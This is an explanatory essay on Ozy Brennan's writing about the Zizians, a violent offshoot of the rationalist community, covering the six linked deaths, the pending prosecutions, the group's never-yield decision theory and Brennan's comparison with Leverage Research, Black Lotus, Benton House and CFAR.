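# Ozy Brennan on the Zizians and the rationalist community's response

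## Who are the Zizians, and what has Ozy Brennan written about them?

The Zizians are a small, loosely connected group around the blogger Ziz LaSota. Prosecutors and reporters have linked them to six violent deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont between November 2022 and January 2025. The group is an offshoot of the rationalist community, a subculture centered on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members care about clear thinking and the dangers of artificial intelligence. Ozy Brennan, a blogger in that community, has tried to explain how it produced the group, mainly in an essay that the magazine *Asterisk* published in August 2025.

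### The rationalist community

The rationalist community formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who in the late 2000s published a long series of blog posts about how people reason badly and how they might reason better. The posts, known as the Sequences, cover probability, cognitive bias and philosophy. They became the founding text of LessWrong, the forum where rationalists still argue with one another. Some readers moved to the Bay Area and rented houses together. In 2012 a few of them founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning.

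Yudkowsky wanted people to use better thinking to address a danger from artificial intelligence. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and he thought these machines would by default pursue goals incompatible with human survival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded, works on that problem, and many other people came to share his worry. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan writes that many rationalists expect artificial general intelligence very soon, and that many also expect it to cause human extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort to prevent it. A person who believes this sees the choice between an ordinary job and a job in AI safety as one that could affect whether humanity survives.

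Most rationalists live with the belief quite calmly. Brennan describes everyday life in the broader community as a mix of gossip, personality conflicts, mutual support and summer barbecues with vegan options.

### LaSota, the boats and the break with CFAR

LaSota, a trans woman from Fairbanks, Alaska, took the danger from AI seriously and moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to do something about it. She went to CFAR events and got to know people in the community. Rent was an obstacle for her, as it was for most newcomers. She and a friend, Gwen Danielson, started the Rationalist Fleet, a plan to buy cheap old boats and let people who wanted to work on saving the world live aboard for very little. In 2017 they and a small crew brought an old tugboat, the *Caleb*, from Alaska to a harbor near Half Moon Bay, south of San Francisco. Old boats are expensive to keep afloat, and the project failed.

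LaSota wrote a blog called *Sinceriously*, and several of her friends had blogs too. Barmann (2026) summarizes their ideas in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*. The group was strictly vegan because they believed that AI will take control of the Earth and that humans should set an example in how they treat innocent animals. They had a theory about the left and right halves of the brain and practiced putting one half to sleep. LaSota believed that trans women had intellectual and moral gifts that other people lacked, and she called herself a "Sith", after the *Star Wars* order. She also held an unusual version of decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, including when others can predict them.

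By 2019 she had turned against the institutions that had drawn her to California, accusing leaders of CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women and covering up misconduct. Some rationalists were warning others about her. That November CFAR held a reunion for its workshop alumni at Westminster Woods, a campground in Sonoma County. LaSota, Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Alexander Leatham arrived in black robes and Guy Fawkes masks and blocked the entrance with vehicles. Sheriff's deputies arrested all four. Leatham had been a promising mathematics student, and Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) dates the unraveling of her life from that arrest.

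In August 2022 the Coast Guard searched San Francisco Bay after a report that LaSota had gone overboard. An obituary ran in Alaska, but she was alive.

### The six deaths

By then, several of the group were living in box trucks on a property in Vallejo, north of San Francisco, owned by an elderly landlord named Curtis Lind, who was about to evict them. Prosecutors allege that one morning in November 2022, Borhanian, Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, attacked him with knives and a sword. Lind lost an eye. Hopkins (2025) reported that Lind shot two of his alleged attackers and killed one of them, Borhanian.

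On New Year's Eve, somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko in the head at their home in Chester Heights, outside Philadelphia. Their daughter Michelle, a friend of LaSota's, turned thirty that day. She had been estranged from them for about a year. A few hours before the shooting, her mother texted her that she was sorry about the rift, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Michelle did not answer. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) takes the rest of the timeline from court filings. A neighbor's camera recorded a vehicle arriving at about 11:29 p.m. and, two minutes later, a high-pitched voice shouting what sounded like "Mom". Police found the bodies on January 2, with two 9mm shell casings nearby and no gun.

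Later that month officers went to a hotel near Philadelphia, where they held Zajko briefly and arrested LaSota on a charge of obstructing the investigation. LaSota got bail and disappeared. For most of the next two years, Barmann writes, the group appears to have avoided attention, living partly on money from Ophelia Bauckholt, a German trans woman who had been a successful quantitative trader in New York. Bauckholt cut off contact with her friends around the summer of 2023. She appears to have paid for two rentals in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which the group seems to have used as an outpost.

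Dao and Leatham spent that time in jail awaiting trial, with Lind as the main witness against them. On January 17, 2025, somebody stabbed Lind, who was 82, to death outside his property. A day earlier, Barmann notes, the county's district attorney had identified him in a statement as the sole eyewitness to the 2022 stabbing. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) reported that prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old who had studied computer science at Oxford, of lying in wait for Lind to keep him from testifying. Snyder seems to have known LaSota mostly through her blog.

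Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agents stopped a car on Interstate 91 in Coventry, Vermont, near the Canadian border. The car carried Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut, who had ties to Snyder. Agent David Maland and Bauckholt died in the gunfight that followed. According to VTDigger, it is unclear what Youngblut was doing in Vermont, though Zajko had lived in Coventry in 2022. Federal prosecutors allege that Zajko supplied the gun that killed Maland.

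| Who died | When and where | Who faces a murder charge |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | November 2022, Vallejo, California | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, although Lind fired the shot |
| Richard Zajko | December 31, 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Michelle Zajko |
| Rita Zajko | December 31, 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Michelle Zajko |
| Curtis Lind | January 17, 2025, Vallejo, California | Maximilian Snyder |
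| David Maland | January 20, 2025, Coventry, Vermont | Teresa Youngblut |
| Ophelia Bauckholt | January 20, 2025, Coventry, Vermont | Nobody |

The often-repeated count of six deaths includes four people whose killings prosecutors attribute to members or admirers of the group. The other two, Borhanian and Bauckholt, belonged to the group and died in fights that, according to the authorities, their own side started. In an open letter of April 2025, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted, Zajko insisted that she and her friends "haven't murdered 6 people", though no prosecutor has alleged that they murdered that many.

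### Where the cases stand

All of the murder cases were still open when reporters last covered them, so accounts of who attacked whom are still allegations. In January 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* counted seven defendants in three states. Pennsylvania has since become the fourth state.

In California, Dao and Leatham face charges of attempting to murder Lind and of murdering Borhanian. Lind shot Borhanian, but Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against 'Zizian' murder suspect following competency claims* explains that under the state's felony murder rule, prosecutors can charge a defendant with a death that occurs during a serious crime, whatever the defendant intended. The court has postponed the trial several times, and in 2025 a judge suspended Dao's case over doubts about fitness to stand trial, as Courthouse News' *Judge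 halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reported. Prosecutors also lost their best witness when Lind was killed. Snyder pleaded not guilty to that murder in March 2025 and could face the death penalty. Another resident of the property has testified about the aftermath of the fight, but Barmann describes that witness as old and infirm and the testimony as reportedly spotty.

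The newest case is in Pennsylvania, where District Attorney Tanner Rouse announced two counts of first-degree murder against Michelle Zajko on June 24, 2026, along with burglary and conspiracy charges. He said there was no "smoking gun", only evidence that investigators had pieced together over years. He was certain that Zajko was in the house and had arranged her parents' deaths, but he left open whether she fired the gun. He also said that she had not acted alone and that he did not know who her partners were. Zajko denies any involvement, and in court filings she has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. The police account makes that hard to believe because the gun had been removed, though somebody else could have taken it.

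Youngblut has pleaded not guilty in federal court in Vermont to Maland's murder, and the death penalty is possible there too. In January 2026, the judge suspended the deadlines for pretrial motions, citing the complexity of the case, and by June there was still no trial date. Zajko faces a separate federal charge in Vermont of lying to buy firearms. She has never appeared in court on that charge, because Maryland has held her since February 2025.

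Police in Maryland had arrested her that month with LaSota and Daniel Blank, a third associate, after a landowner complained about suspicious people parked in box trucks on his property. All three were charged under state law with trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession, and the charges were still pending in June 2026. A federal grand jury then indicted LaSota, who had skipped court in Pennsylvania, for possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive from justice. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland says she had a .50 caliber rifle, a handgun and hundreds of rounds.

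That federal case has moved slowly. In March 2026 the court was due to hear arguments about suppressing evidence from the arrest, but LaSota's lawyer instead asked for a competency evaluation. According to Courthouse News, the lawyer told the judge that LaSota equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organized crime ring. LaSota said that her lawyer had a conflict of interest and that she wanted to represent herself, according to The Banner. The judge ordered the evaluation. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported on November 12 that she will act as her own lawyer. American courts allow that only for competent defendants, so the evaluation presumably did not stop the case.

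Neither LaSota nor Blank faces charges for any of the six deaths. Authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader. ABC News reported that, according to her lawyers, she avoids the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. The dispute over the label matters because "Zizian" can mean someone who lived in the trucks with LaSota or someone who read her posts and agreed with them.

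### Brennan's writing on the subject

Brennan is an animal welfare researcher and science fiction author who blogs at *Thing of Things*. A 2022 post there, "Rationalists and the Cultic Milieu", applies the sociologist Colin Campbell's idea of the "cultic milieu" to the rationalists. Campbell coined the term in 1972 for the loose culture of people who seek knowledge that mainstream authorities reject. He observed that individual cults tend to be short-lived while the milieu persists and keeps producing new ones, which suggests that the milieu is more interesting than any single group.

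In the 2025 essay, Brennan counts about six small rationalist groups that came to believe very odd things, and thinks some of them did no harm. The Zizians are the most famous of these groups and the only one linked to deaths. The essay gives at least as much space to two others, the Burning Man camp Black Lotus and the organization Leverage Research. Brennan calls such groups "dysfunctional", which avoids an argument about what counts as a cult and lets the essay compare groups that did very different amounts of damage.

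Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with various groups on the edges of the community, including all three of these, and also spoke to people who knew the community in its early years. Brennan found it most revealing to ask what day-to-day life in the group had been like. People from intense groups that turned out well also answered this question, including people from Benton House, the first rationalist group house, which set out to recruit talented young rationalists. Their answers allow the essay to compare the bad cases with better ones, although Brennan chose the comparisons and did not try to sample groups systematically.

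Most of the ten interviewees are anonymous. Three are named: Mike Blume, who lived at Benton House; Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of dysfunctional groups, rationalist and otherwise; and Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage. Brennan does not say how many of the interviewees knew each group.

Brennan discloses close ties to the interviewees, who included exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Brennan claims that because of these ties, people in a community that is often hostile to outsiders talked with unusual honesty. That seems right, and it is hard to imagine an outside reporter getting some of the material on Leverage. The drawback is that a circle of acquaintances may share a way of telling the story, and readers cannot check an anonymous account against its source. Brennan does include some disagreement.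 One interviewee describes a kind of cult that forms when friends shut themselves in a house to talk. Brennan more or less thinks the Zizians fit this description, but notes in a footnote that the interviewee does not.

Brennan also had less access to the Zizians than to Leverage and Black Lotus, where people who had been inside the groups could describe their own experience. Brennan writes that the Zizians have no former members and that those who join tend to drop their old friends, so the essay's account of life inside the group comes from people who knew some of its members. Brennan calls anything said about its internal workings "inherently speculative".

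## Did the group's beliefs cause the violence?

Brennan calls any account of the group speculative, then immediately makes a very confident claim about it. Brennan writes that the Zizians stabbed their landlord and got into a shootout with the police because they believed "an obscure version of decision theory" under which a person should always escalate in response to a threat.

That goes against what Brennan takes to be a common academic view, that abusive groups control their members through threats, sleep deprivation, isolation or a manipulative leader, and that their beliefs are mostly rationalizations. Brennan does not name any academics, so readers cannot check whether the summary is fair. Most of the interviewees, none of them former Zizians, insisted that beliefs were the core of the problem in their own groups. They can say what they believed, but they may be less reliable about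 what caused their behavior, since people who act under pressure also tend to explain their conduct by their reasons.

### The case for never backing down

People usually make threats because they expect to get something. If everybody knows that someone will fight to the end, however small the stakes, threatening that person brings a fight and no gain, so sensible people will not try it. Keeping the promise to fight would be ruinous, but the person who made it might never have to.

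Some invented numbers illustrate when this works. Suppose a person loses 3 by yielding to a threat and 20 by fighting, and other people always threaten someone who yields. A person who yields then loses 3 every time. A person who always fights loses 20*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of a threat. Fighting is the better policy only if 20*p* is less than 3, so *p* must be below 15%. A fearsome reputation therefore has to prevent more than 85% of the threats.

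Once a threat has arrived, fighting leaves a person 17 worse off than yielding, so someone who considers only the consequences from then on would give in. A believer in the doctrine fights anyway, reasoning that being the sort of person who accepts this loss keeps threats away. *The Zizians*, Mojave's hostile pseudonymous profile, lists "collapse the timeline" among the group's phrases for this. Refusing to yield supposedly rules out the course of events in which the threat is made.

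The policy helps only if other people know about it and change their behavior because of it. The Border Patrol agents in Vermont didn't know about it. *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (Beam, 2025) reports that officers had been following Youngblut and Bauckholt for days because a hotel employee had seen them in black tactical gear, Youngblut with a gun. If the agents had known that the two would shoot, they would presumably have brought more officers. When the policy doesn't affect whether the threat comes, *p* is the same for the fighter and the yielder, and the fighter loses 20 where the yielder loses 3. The 20 is also far too low for a gunfight with federal agents. If the loss from fighting is 300, the policy has to bring *p* below 1%.

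Lind's case is similar. His tenants had stopped paying rent during California's pandemic moratorium on evictions and, Beam reports, still refused to pay when it ended, so he arranged an eviction date with the sheriff's office. A landlord who expected violence might have hesitated, but by Lind's account the attack surprised him, and a policy he did not know about could not deter him. The sheriff does not back down either, for much the same reason, since a state that gave way to violent tenants would get more of them. When both sides are committed to never yielding, they fight and the stronger side wins. Mojave complains that LaSota's followers apply the rule of never yielding everywhere, without considering how strong the other side is.

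### What functional decision theory recommends

The doctrine derives from a respectable theory, functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, developed for situations in which someone else can predict a person's choice. In the standard example, Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes seems to be worth an extra $1,000, yet people who reason this way nearly always find the closed box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares advise the player to choose as if setting the output of their decision process everywhere it occurs, including in the predictor's model of it. A player who follows this advice takes only the closed box and nearly always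 gets the million.

LaSota did not invent the idea that a rational person refuses to give in to threats. A blackmailer who can predict his victim is like the predictor with the boxes. If he foresees that she will not pay, he has no reason to send the letter. The LessWrong post *Iran and FDT* calls this one of the strongest formal arguments for never giving in to threats, but doubts that it works in practice, on the grounds that Iran comes closest to following the advice and has ended up much worse off than it needed to be. Yudkowsky defends a version of the idea. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes him as writing that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade but "doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats".

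Rationalists on LessWrong have nevertheless argued that she misread the theory. If "misread" means that she dropped its conditions, I think the comparison supports them on several points.

The theory applies where the other side predicts one's choice, but a commenter on a post by LaSota's old friend Gwen Danielson notes that she seems to have wanted the same refusal even against people who predict nothing. In this literature, a threat is also something the other side would not do without hope of a concession, which rules out an eviction for unpaid rent or a traffic stop. Refusing to give anything up also differs from escalating. Yudkowsky's comparison in the quoted passage is with a rock, which nobody can usefully threaten but which also does not attack anyone.

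Ziz's defenders say that "always retaliate" is a caricature, because she favored retaliation that makes things worse, but only when it is predictable enough to prevent the conflict. That view is closer to the original theory, but it makes a surprise attack on a landlord even harder to justify.

Rationalists also disagree about what the theory requires in practice. MIRI once paid a settlement to a man who had harassed its staff for months. Danielson, in *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz's character*, counts this as giving in to blackmail. A commenter there replied that the man had lost far more in time, legal costs and reputation than he gained, so the payment gave nobody a reason to copy him. On this view, keeping extortion unprofitable is enough to deter it, and an occasional small payment does no harm.

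### How far the evidence goes

Brennan's best evidence is that the Zizians argued for their decision theory for years before anybody got hurt, so they probably didn't invent it afterward as an excuse. Other sources support this. In a blog post about her boat project, LaSota described a bitter fight with a housemate and wrote that she had felt obliged not to let him profit from aggression. She considered wrecking his car. Mojave's profile, which mentions none of the six deaths and seems to predate them, warned that people who never surrender to a stronger opponent end up in jail or dead.

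Brennan calls the group's arguments serious and coherent. This is slightly at odds with the nickname "the incomprehensible cluster", which Brennan told Beam other rationalists gave the group on the chat platform Discord.

Brennan uses the word "speculative" within a sentence of calling the interviews and personal experience behind the claim "unequivocal". The two words are compatible if they refer to different things. Outsiders could read the group's blogs and argue with its members online, so they could be quite sure what the members believed, but they could not see who decided to attack Lind or what anyone said beforehand. Brennan can reasonably call the evidence about the belief "unequivocal", but the link between that belief and a particular stabbing is still an inference.

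The doctrine also fits some of the killings better than others. It fits the Vermont shootout well, if the prosecutors' account is right, and the 2022 attack on Lind fairly well. Brennan mentions only those two events when making the claim. Nobody has reported a threat from Richard and Rita Zajko that would explain their deaths. The doctrine could cover their deaths if any conflict with their daughter counted as a threat, but then it wouldn't explain why this conflict ended in murder.

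An earlier episode shows how easily observers can attribute behavior to decision theory when it had another cause. Mojave guessed that the doctrine explained why the protesters at the 2019 CFAR reunion screamed at the police. When a commenter suggested something similar to Danielson, one of the four people arrested, Danielson said no. Danielson and LaSota, at least, had been following advice from lawyers on YouTube to say almost nothing and sign nothing. That advice does not explain everything, since a sheriff's lieutenant told Beam that the protesters made strange sounds under questioning.

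Danielson's 2026 post also qualifies the claim that the Zizians have no former members. Danielson lived with LaSota, Borhanian and Leatham and says they parted in March 2022, eight months before the attack on Lind. Danielson can only speculate about the killings and has an obvious interest in defending an old friend, but describes a change in LaSota's beliefs. Danielson writes that after 2019, LaSota mostly came to accept that any moral flaw in a person was a sign of eventual total betrayal. Danielson thinks LaSota held this idea cautiously but that people around her did not. If so, the dangerous belief was partly about who counts as an enemy, and a rule against backing down would make that belief more dangerous.

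### Snyder as a test case

Brennan points out that Maximilian Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota, beyond reading her blog, before his arrest for killing Lind. He therefore looks like someone nobody could have coerced. If he killed for the group without living in it, sleep deprivation and a domineering leader cannot explain the killing.

Snyder's statement gives this only limited support. SFist's *Suspect in Vallejo Murder Distances Himself From Zizian Cult* (2025) describes a letter that he dictated from jail to a *San Francisco Chronicle* reporter. He said that he was not one of LaSota's friends and that, as far as he knew, neither she nor her friends endorsed him. The letter is about veganism and is addressed to Yudkowsky. Snyder called himself one of Yudkowsky's students and begged him to reconsider whether animals are people. He refused to say why Lind died or whether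 anyone had given him instructions.

He also had a personal connection to LaSota's circle. SFist reports that a marriage license from November 2024 links him to Youngblut, who had been living in North Carolina with Bauckholt. Even if he never met LaSota, he could have felt loyalty to people in her circle or pressure from them. Prosecutors allege that he wanted to silence a witness, a familiar motive in criminal cases that doesn't require decision theory. That motive doesn't explain why a young man with no known tie to Lind's property would care so much about the defendants, though shared beliefs plausibly could. The case is therefore decent evidence that ideas can spread without a leader present, but only weak evidence that the escalation doctrine was the idea that mattered.

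### Isolation and "hemispheric sleep"

Brennan does not deny that the group's way of life made things worse. Isolation probably made the beliefs seem more plausible, because people check their ideas against those of the people around them. Several interviewees said the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was that they disappeared from the internet for a few months and then appeared in a news story as wanted by the police for murder.

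The other contributing factor is "hemispheric sleep", the group's practice of putting half of the brain to sleep, which Brennan thinks probably left members less able to reason. Mojave describes tired people keeping one eye closed and the other busy until one side of the body went numb, then trying to work out which parts of their personality belonged to which half. LaSota held that each half was a separate person, permanently either good or "nongood". By Mojave's account, LaSota considered both of her own halves good and told nearly all recruits that only one of theirs was, which put her morally above them.

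Closing one eye does not rest one hemisphere of the brain, because each human eye sends roughly half of its nerve fibers to each side. The practice could, however, keep exhausted people from sleeping properly while giving them a false sense of rest. Mojave, relying on an unnamed source, blames it in part for the suicide of a participant, Maia Pasek. Danielson disputes the picture of LaSota's role, saying that the two of them tried to talk Pasek out of it. Danielson also complains that outsiders have distorted the theory of the hemispheres, which Danielson developed and has yet to publish.

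Brennan lists sleep deprivation and isolation among the things that academics consider the real means of control. In this group, though, members lost sleep because of a belief about the brain, and the lost sleep may have made their beliefs harder to question. It is difficult to say whether the beliefs or the sleep loss came first, and it may not be possible to treat either as secondary.

### Revenge, illness and self-defense

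Beam wrote in *The New York Times* that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from "a mix of revenge and mental health problems". He gives little direct evidence for this claim, and elsewhere in the article he reports that LaSota became obsessed with a theory she took to mean that one should never back down. Revenge could partly explain Lind's murder, since he had shot Borhanian and was about to testify against her friends. It might also explain the Zajko case, since Michelle Zajko had written on a blog about "abuse" by her parents, though Beam notes that she might stand to inherit their estate. It does little to explain Vermont, where the agents were strangers. Revenge is also hard to distinguish from the doctrine, because a person who believes in punishing every aggressor will do what a vengeful person does.

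Mental illness is a plausible contributing cause but hard to establish from outside. Danielson describes deteriorating psychologically while living with the group in 2020 and 2021, and blames trauma from the 2019 arrest and its aftermath. Yudkowsky told Beam that some of the eccentric people whom early rationalists tolerated turned out to be "genuinely crazy", in a way that spread to susceptible people. The competency proceedings for Dao and LaSota do not settle the matter, because they concern whether a defendant can take part in a trial now, not the defendant's state of mind at the time of a crime. Illness would also leave the form of the violence unexplained, since few mentally ill people do anything like attack a landlord with a sword.

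Zvi Mowshowitz, another rationalist blogger, puts more weight on LaSota herself. He told Beam there was about a 55% chance that she would be leading a different cult if she had never found rationalism. His estimate is a guess, and it leaves a large chance that the ideas made the difference. Even if she had led a different cult, it might not have killed anyone.

Supporters of the group have a simpler explanation for the 2022 attack, which is that Lind attacked first and his tenants defended themselves. If a jury accepted this, Brennan's theory would lose one of its two main examples, because self-defense doesn't take a special decision theory to explain. In Lind's account, as Beam retells it, a tenant asked him to look at a leaking outdoor tap, and he blacked out as he bent down. He woke covered in stab wounds, with a sword through his chest and three people with knives standing over him,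 and then he shot. Danielson, who lived on Lind's boat for most of 2018, remembers him as kind and says that he might have threatened people later, but that this was not his general character. Lind's injuries make self-defense hard to believe, although he died before a trial jury could hear him.

### An organized group or a readership?

According to Beam, the word "Zizian" comes from the anonymous website that warned people about LaSota and was the source of Mojave's profile. The word can refer to the blog's sympathetic readers or, more narrowly, to a small group that planned crimes together. Zajko rejects the second description, writing "We aren't a murder cult" in a letter from jail that Dodds quotes in *'Zizian' follower named 'person of interest' in her parents' killing*.

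Some coordination is hard to deny. Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Blank together in Maryland, and prosecutors allege that Zajko supplied the gun used in Vermont. One sympathetic reader of the blog had told an interviewer that there was no organization at all, but conceded after the later arrests that people were evidently talking to each other and coordinating in some way. How much they coordinated, and whether LaSota directed any of it, is still unknown.

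The two meanings call for different explanations. For someone who only read the blog, beliefs have to be most of the explanation, because little else connects that person to the crime. But most of the blog's readers have never been accused of violence, and Danielson, who says they shared much of LaSota's cynicism in early 2022, walked away. People who lived in the trucks had the same ideas, but they were also exhausted, in legal trouble and facing eviction, and their friends expected loyalty.

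## Why does Brennan think rationalists were vulnerable to such groups?

Exhaustion and loyalty might explain why people stayed in LaSota's trucks, but not why anyone went looking for such a group. Brennan has offered two explanations. The 2022 post is about the kind of person who becomes a rationalist, and the 2025 essay is mostly about what can happen to that person afterward.

### The cultic milieu

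In 2022 Brennan was puzzled that rationalists kept becoming traditional Catholics, getting into chakras, trying to summon demons or joining the alt-right, since training in clear thinking should have made all of that less likely. Brennan argued that people become rationalists because they distrust authority, want to figure things out for themselves and like knowing secrets, not because they are especially good at thinking. Campbell had described people like that fifty years earlier.

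The ideas in Campbell's cultic milieu often contradict one another. They share the appeal that the authorities reject them, so someone who believes in astrology can come to believe in aliens without changing their outlook much. Scholars of spirituality have used the concept in a similar way. Harambam (2024), in *Conspirituality*, notes that they had connected the milieu with conspiracy theories before wellness influencers started posting about 5G and Bill Gates.

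Brennan does not place the rationalist community as a whole in the milieu, since rationalists read economists and historians rather than ufologists, and Brennan thinks they are right more often. But a taste for rejected ideas doesn't depend on whether the ideas are true. The same taste could lead someone to worry about AI before most experts did and to worry about demons ten years later.

The argument fits some cases better than others. Laurenson's July 2026 article, *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, reports that some Leverage Research staff began going to Latin Mass in 2019, which is almost exactly what Brennan had described. But they had just been through months of fear about invisible mental contagion, and a Sikh colleague had recommended orthodox religion as the best remedy, so they may have wanted relief more than secrets. Disappointment is another possible route. *Rational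 Magic*, in The New Atlantis, describes the "postrationalists", a loose online subculture of people who left rationalism or its neighboring movements because they were disillusioned.

The Zizians' escalation doctrine is a harder case, because LaSota adapted it from ideas that rationalists already held. The environment of the rationalist community also does not explain why some people with odd beliefs hurt others and most do not.

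### The four groups Brennan compares

Brennan's 2025 essay compares groups that ended very differently, and it covers Leverage Research in the most detail. The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011 to improve the world by first working out how the mind works. Its staff drew diagrams of one another's beliefs and goals, which they called charting, and spent hours "debugging" the ones they wanted to change. Later they took up bodywork, a form of therapeutic touch, and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Brennan writes that by the end, factions were fighting one another with occult rituals, and even deciding who would pick up the groceries meant working around somebody's belief in magic.

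Leverage consisted of many small research groups, some of which stayed fairly normal. According to Brennan's interviewees, everyone in the bad groups was both a victim and a perpetrator. A trainer who broke someone down for six hours might be losing sleep to panic attacks from her own sessions.

At Black Lotus, the Burning Man camp, the trouble came from the leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. The camp borrowed ideas from a role-playing game, *Mage: the Ascension*, to help members ignore social norms and act more freely. Dill supposedly understood these ideas best, which gave him a lot of control. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves, and he picked apart outsiders' choices to find the hidden motive. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long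 to trust people again. Another still cherishes his memories of the camp when Dill was away.

Benton House turned out much better. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. He learned it, and his depression lifted. Today he works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health. Brennan uses his story to show that personal troubles and grand beliefs need not ruin someone if the people around him help him become independent.

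CFAR is Brennan's other success. It teaches people to change how they think, much as Leverage did, but it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and it dropped techniques that did not seem to make people better off. I think CFAR is a less clear success than Brennan suggests, because it once vouched for Dill, the leader of one of the bad groups, who had volunteered and worked there. The journalist Max Read quotes reporting on the case in a newsletter about the Zizians, written soon after the Vermont shootout. In 2018 two people accused Dill of abusing them. A CFAR committee responded with a summary of its investigation into earlier claims. The summary largely cleared him and praised him for "a rare kind of agency", a quality rationalists consider a virtue. After an outcry, CFAR apologized, disbanded the committee and banned him.

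Jessica Taylor, whom Brennan interviewed, has written about psychotic breaks around MIRI and CFAR and about people in power there "debugging" their subordinates. The blogger Scott Alexander instead blamed the breaks on a circle around a former head of MIRI, and Taylor disputed his account. Brennan concedes only that CFAR occasionally blurred the lines between developing a curriculum, managing staff and giving therapy.

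### Who joins, and who can leave

Brennan thinks the Sequences implicitly promise that there is an art of thinking better, and that anyone who learns it can fix their life and join the small elite who will shape humanity's future. Brennan says this is untrue, but newcomers who believe it want a trustworthy authority to remake them and give them a part in the plan. Instead, they find ordinary people, whose methods they could have learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Yudkowsky shows little interest in being their guru, so they may keep looking for one.

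The promise appeals most to people whose lives are going badly. Brennan writes that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in precarious positions. Many were mentally ill or traumatized, and some could barely pay for a place to sleep in the Bay Area. Transgender people were especially likely to join, which Brennan attributes to rejection by their families and the difficulty of finding friends who accept them. People in such positions are easier to mistreat and have fewer places to go. Elizabeth Van Nostrand told Brennan that people can have very different experiences in the same organization, depending partly on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

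A group can also create that dependence itself. James Dama, a central figure in Laurenson's article, had a doctorate in chemical physics and a fellowship at Columbia when Leverage recruited him. But once people arrived, many lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and foreign staff needed their jobs to keep their visas.

Traits that make someone sympathetic to a group don't predict much by themselves. In iosphere's *Why I could have been a Zizian* (2025), a reporter who covered the case for *The Independent* recognizes much of herself in the Zizians. She is trans and autistic, and she thinks autism explains more of the resemblance than being trans does, because she knows the urge to follow an argument to its end, however inconvenient. As a teenager she was enthralled by the idea of superhuman AI. She never joined a rationalist community, and she doesn't claim to know why her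 life went differently.

One of Brennan's interviewees blames the older rationalists, who got help when the community was small and then preferred to be around people who already had their lives in order. Brennan is not sure about this, because the early community had its failures and the current one still supports many people.

### Distrust of experts and "taking ideas seriously"

Taylor thinks that many rationalists "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". In Brennan's account, someone concludes that society is badly wrong about an important question, realizes that they can't work out the answer alone, and looks for a person who seems to have thought about it harder. Neither society's usual checks nor their own judgment will then catch that person's mistakes. Brennan adds that effective altruists, members of a neighboring movement devoted to doing good efficiently,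 also defer too much, but the result is only poorly thought-out opinions about charities.

Laurenson describes a good example of the problem. Tyler Alterman had left academic psychology amid worries that many of its findings could not be replicated. Anders asked him to imagine taking a pill that made him float off the ground, then another that did the same, and whether he would need a controlled trial to believe it. Alterman and others concluded that they could find important truths by looking for very large effects. That is reasonable for levitation, which has no obvious rival explanation. But Leverage went on to study trances, shaking and strange sensations, where a control group would have been useful because people can produce these effects simply by expecting them.

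Mistaken beliefs do more damage when people act on them. Rationalists admire taking ideas seriously, which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it. They also admire agency, which can mean breaking rules to reach a goal. Brennan points out that enormous numbers of people have tried the normal way of living, so its results are known. Someone with a new theory of psychology has no such record. At Leverage, a person who "reported" while using its technique that they did not love their partner might end the relationship, when they had only been irritated that day.

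Brennan doesn't want rationalists to give up these virtues. Rationalists were right about COVID-19 while others were saying masks didn't work, and they were among the first to warn about AI. I think this is fair, but it means the same disposition has to explain both the successes and the disasters.

### Long conversations and outside goals

Brennan's most original finding came from people's answers about daily life. Members of bad groups remembered "really tense ten-hour conversations" about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. In contrast, someone at Benton House learned to drive, and a person from a group that turned out well once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok.

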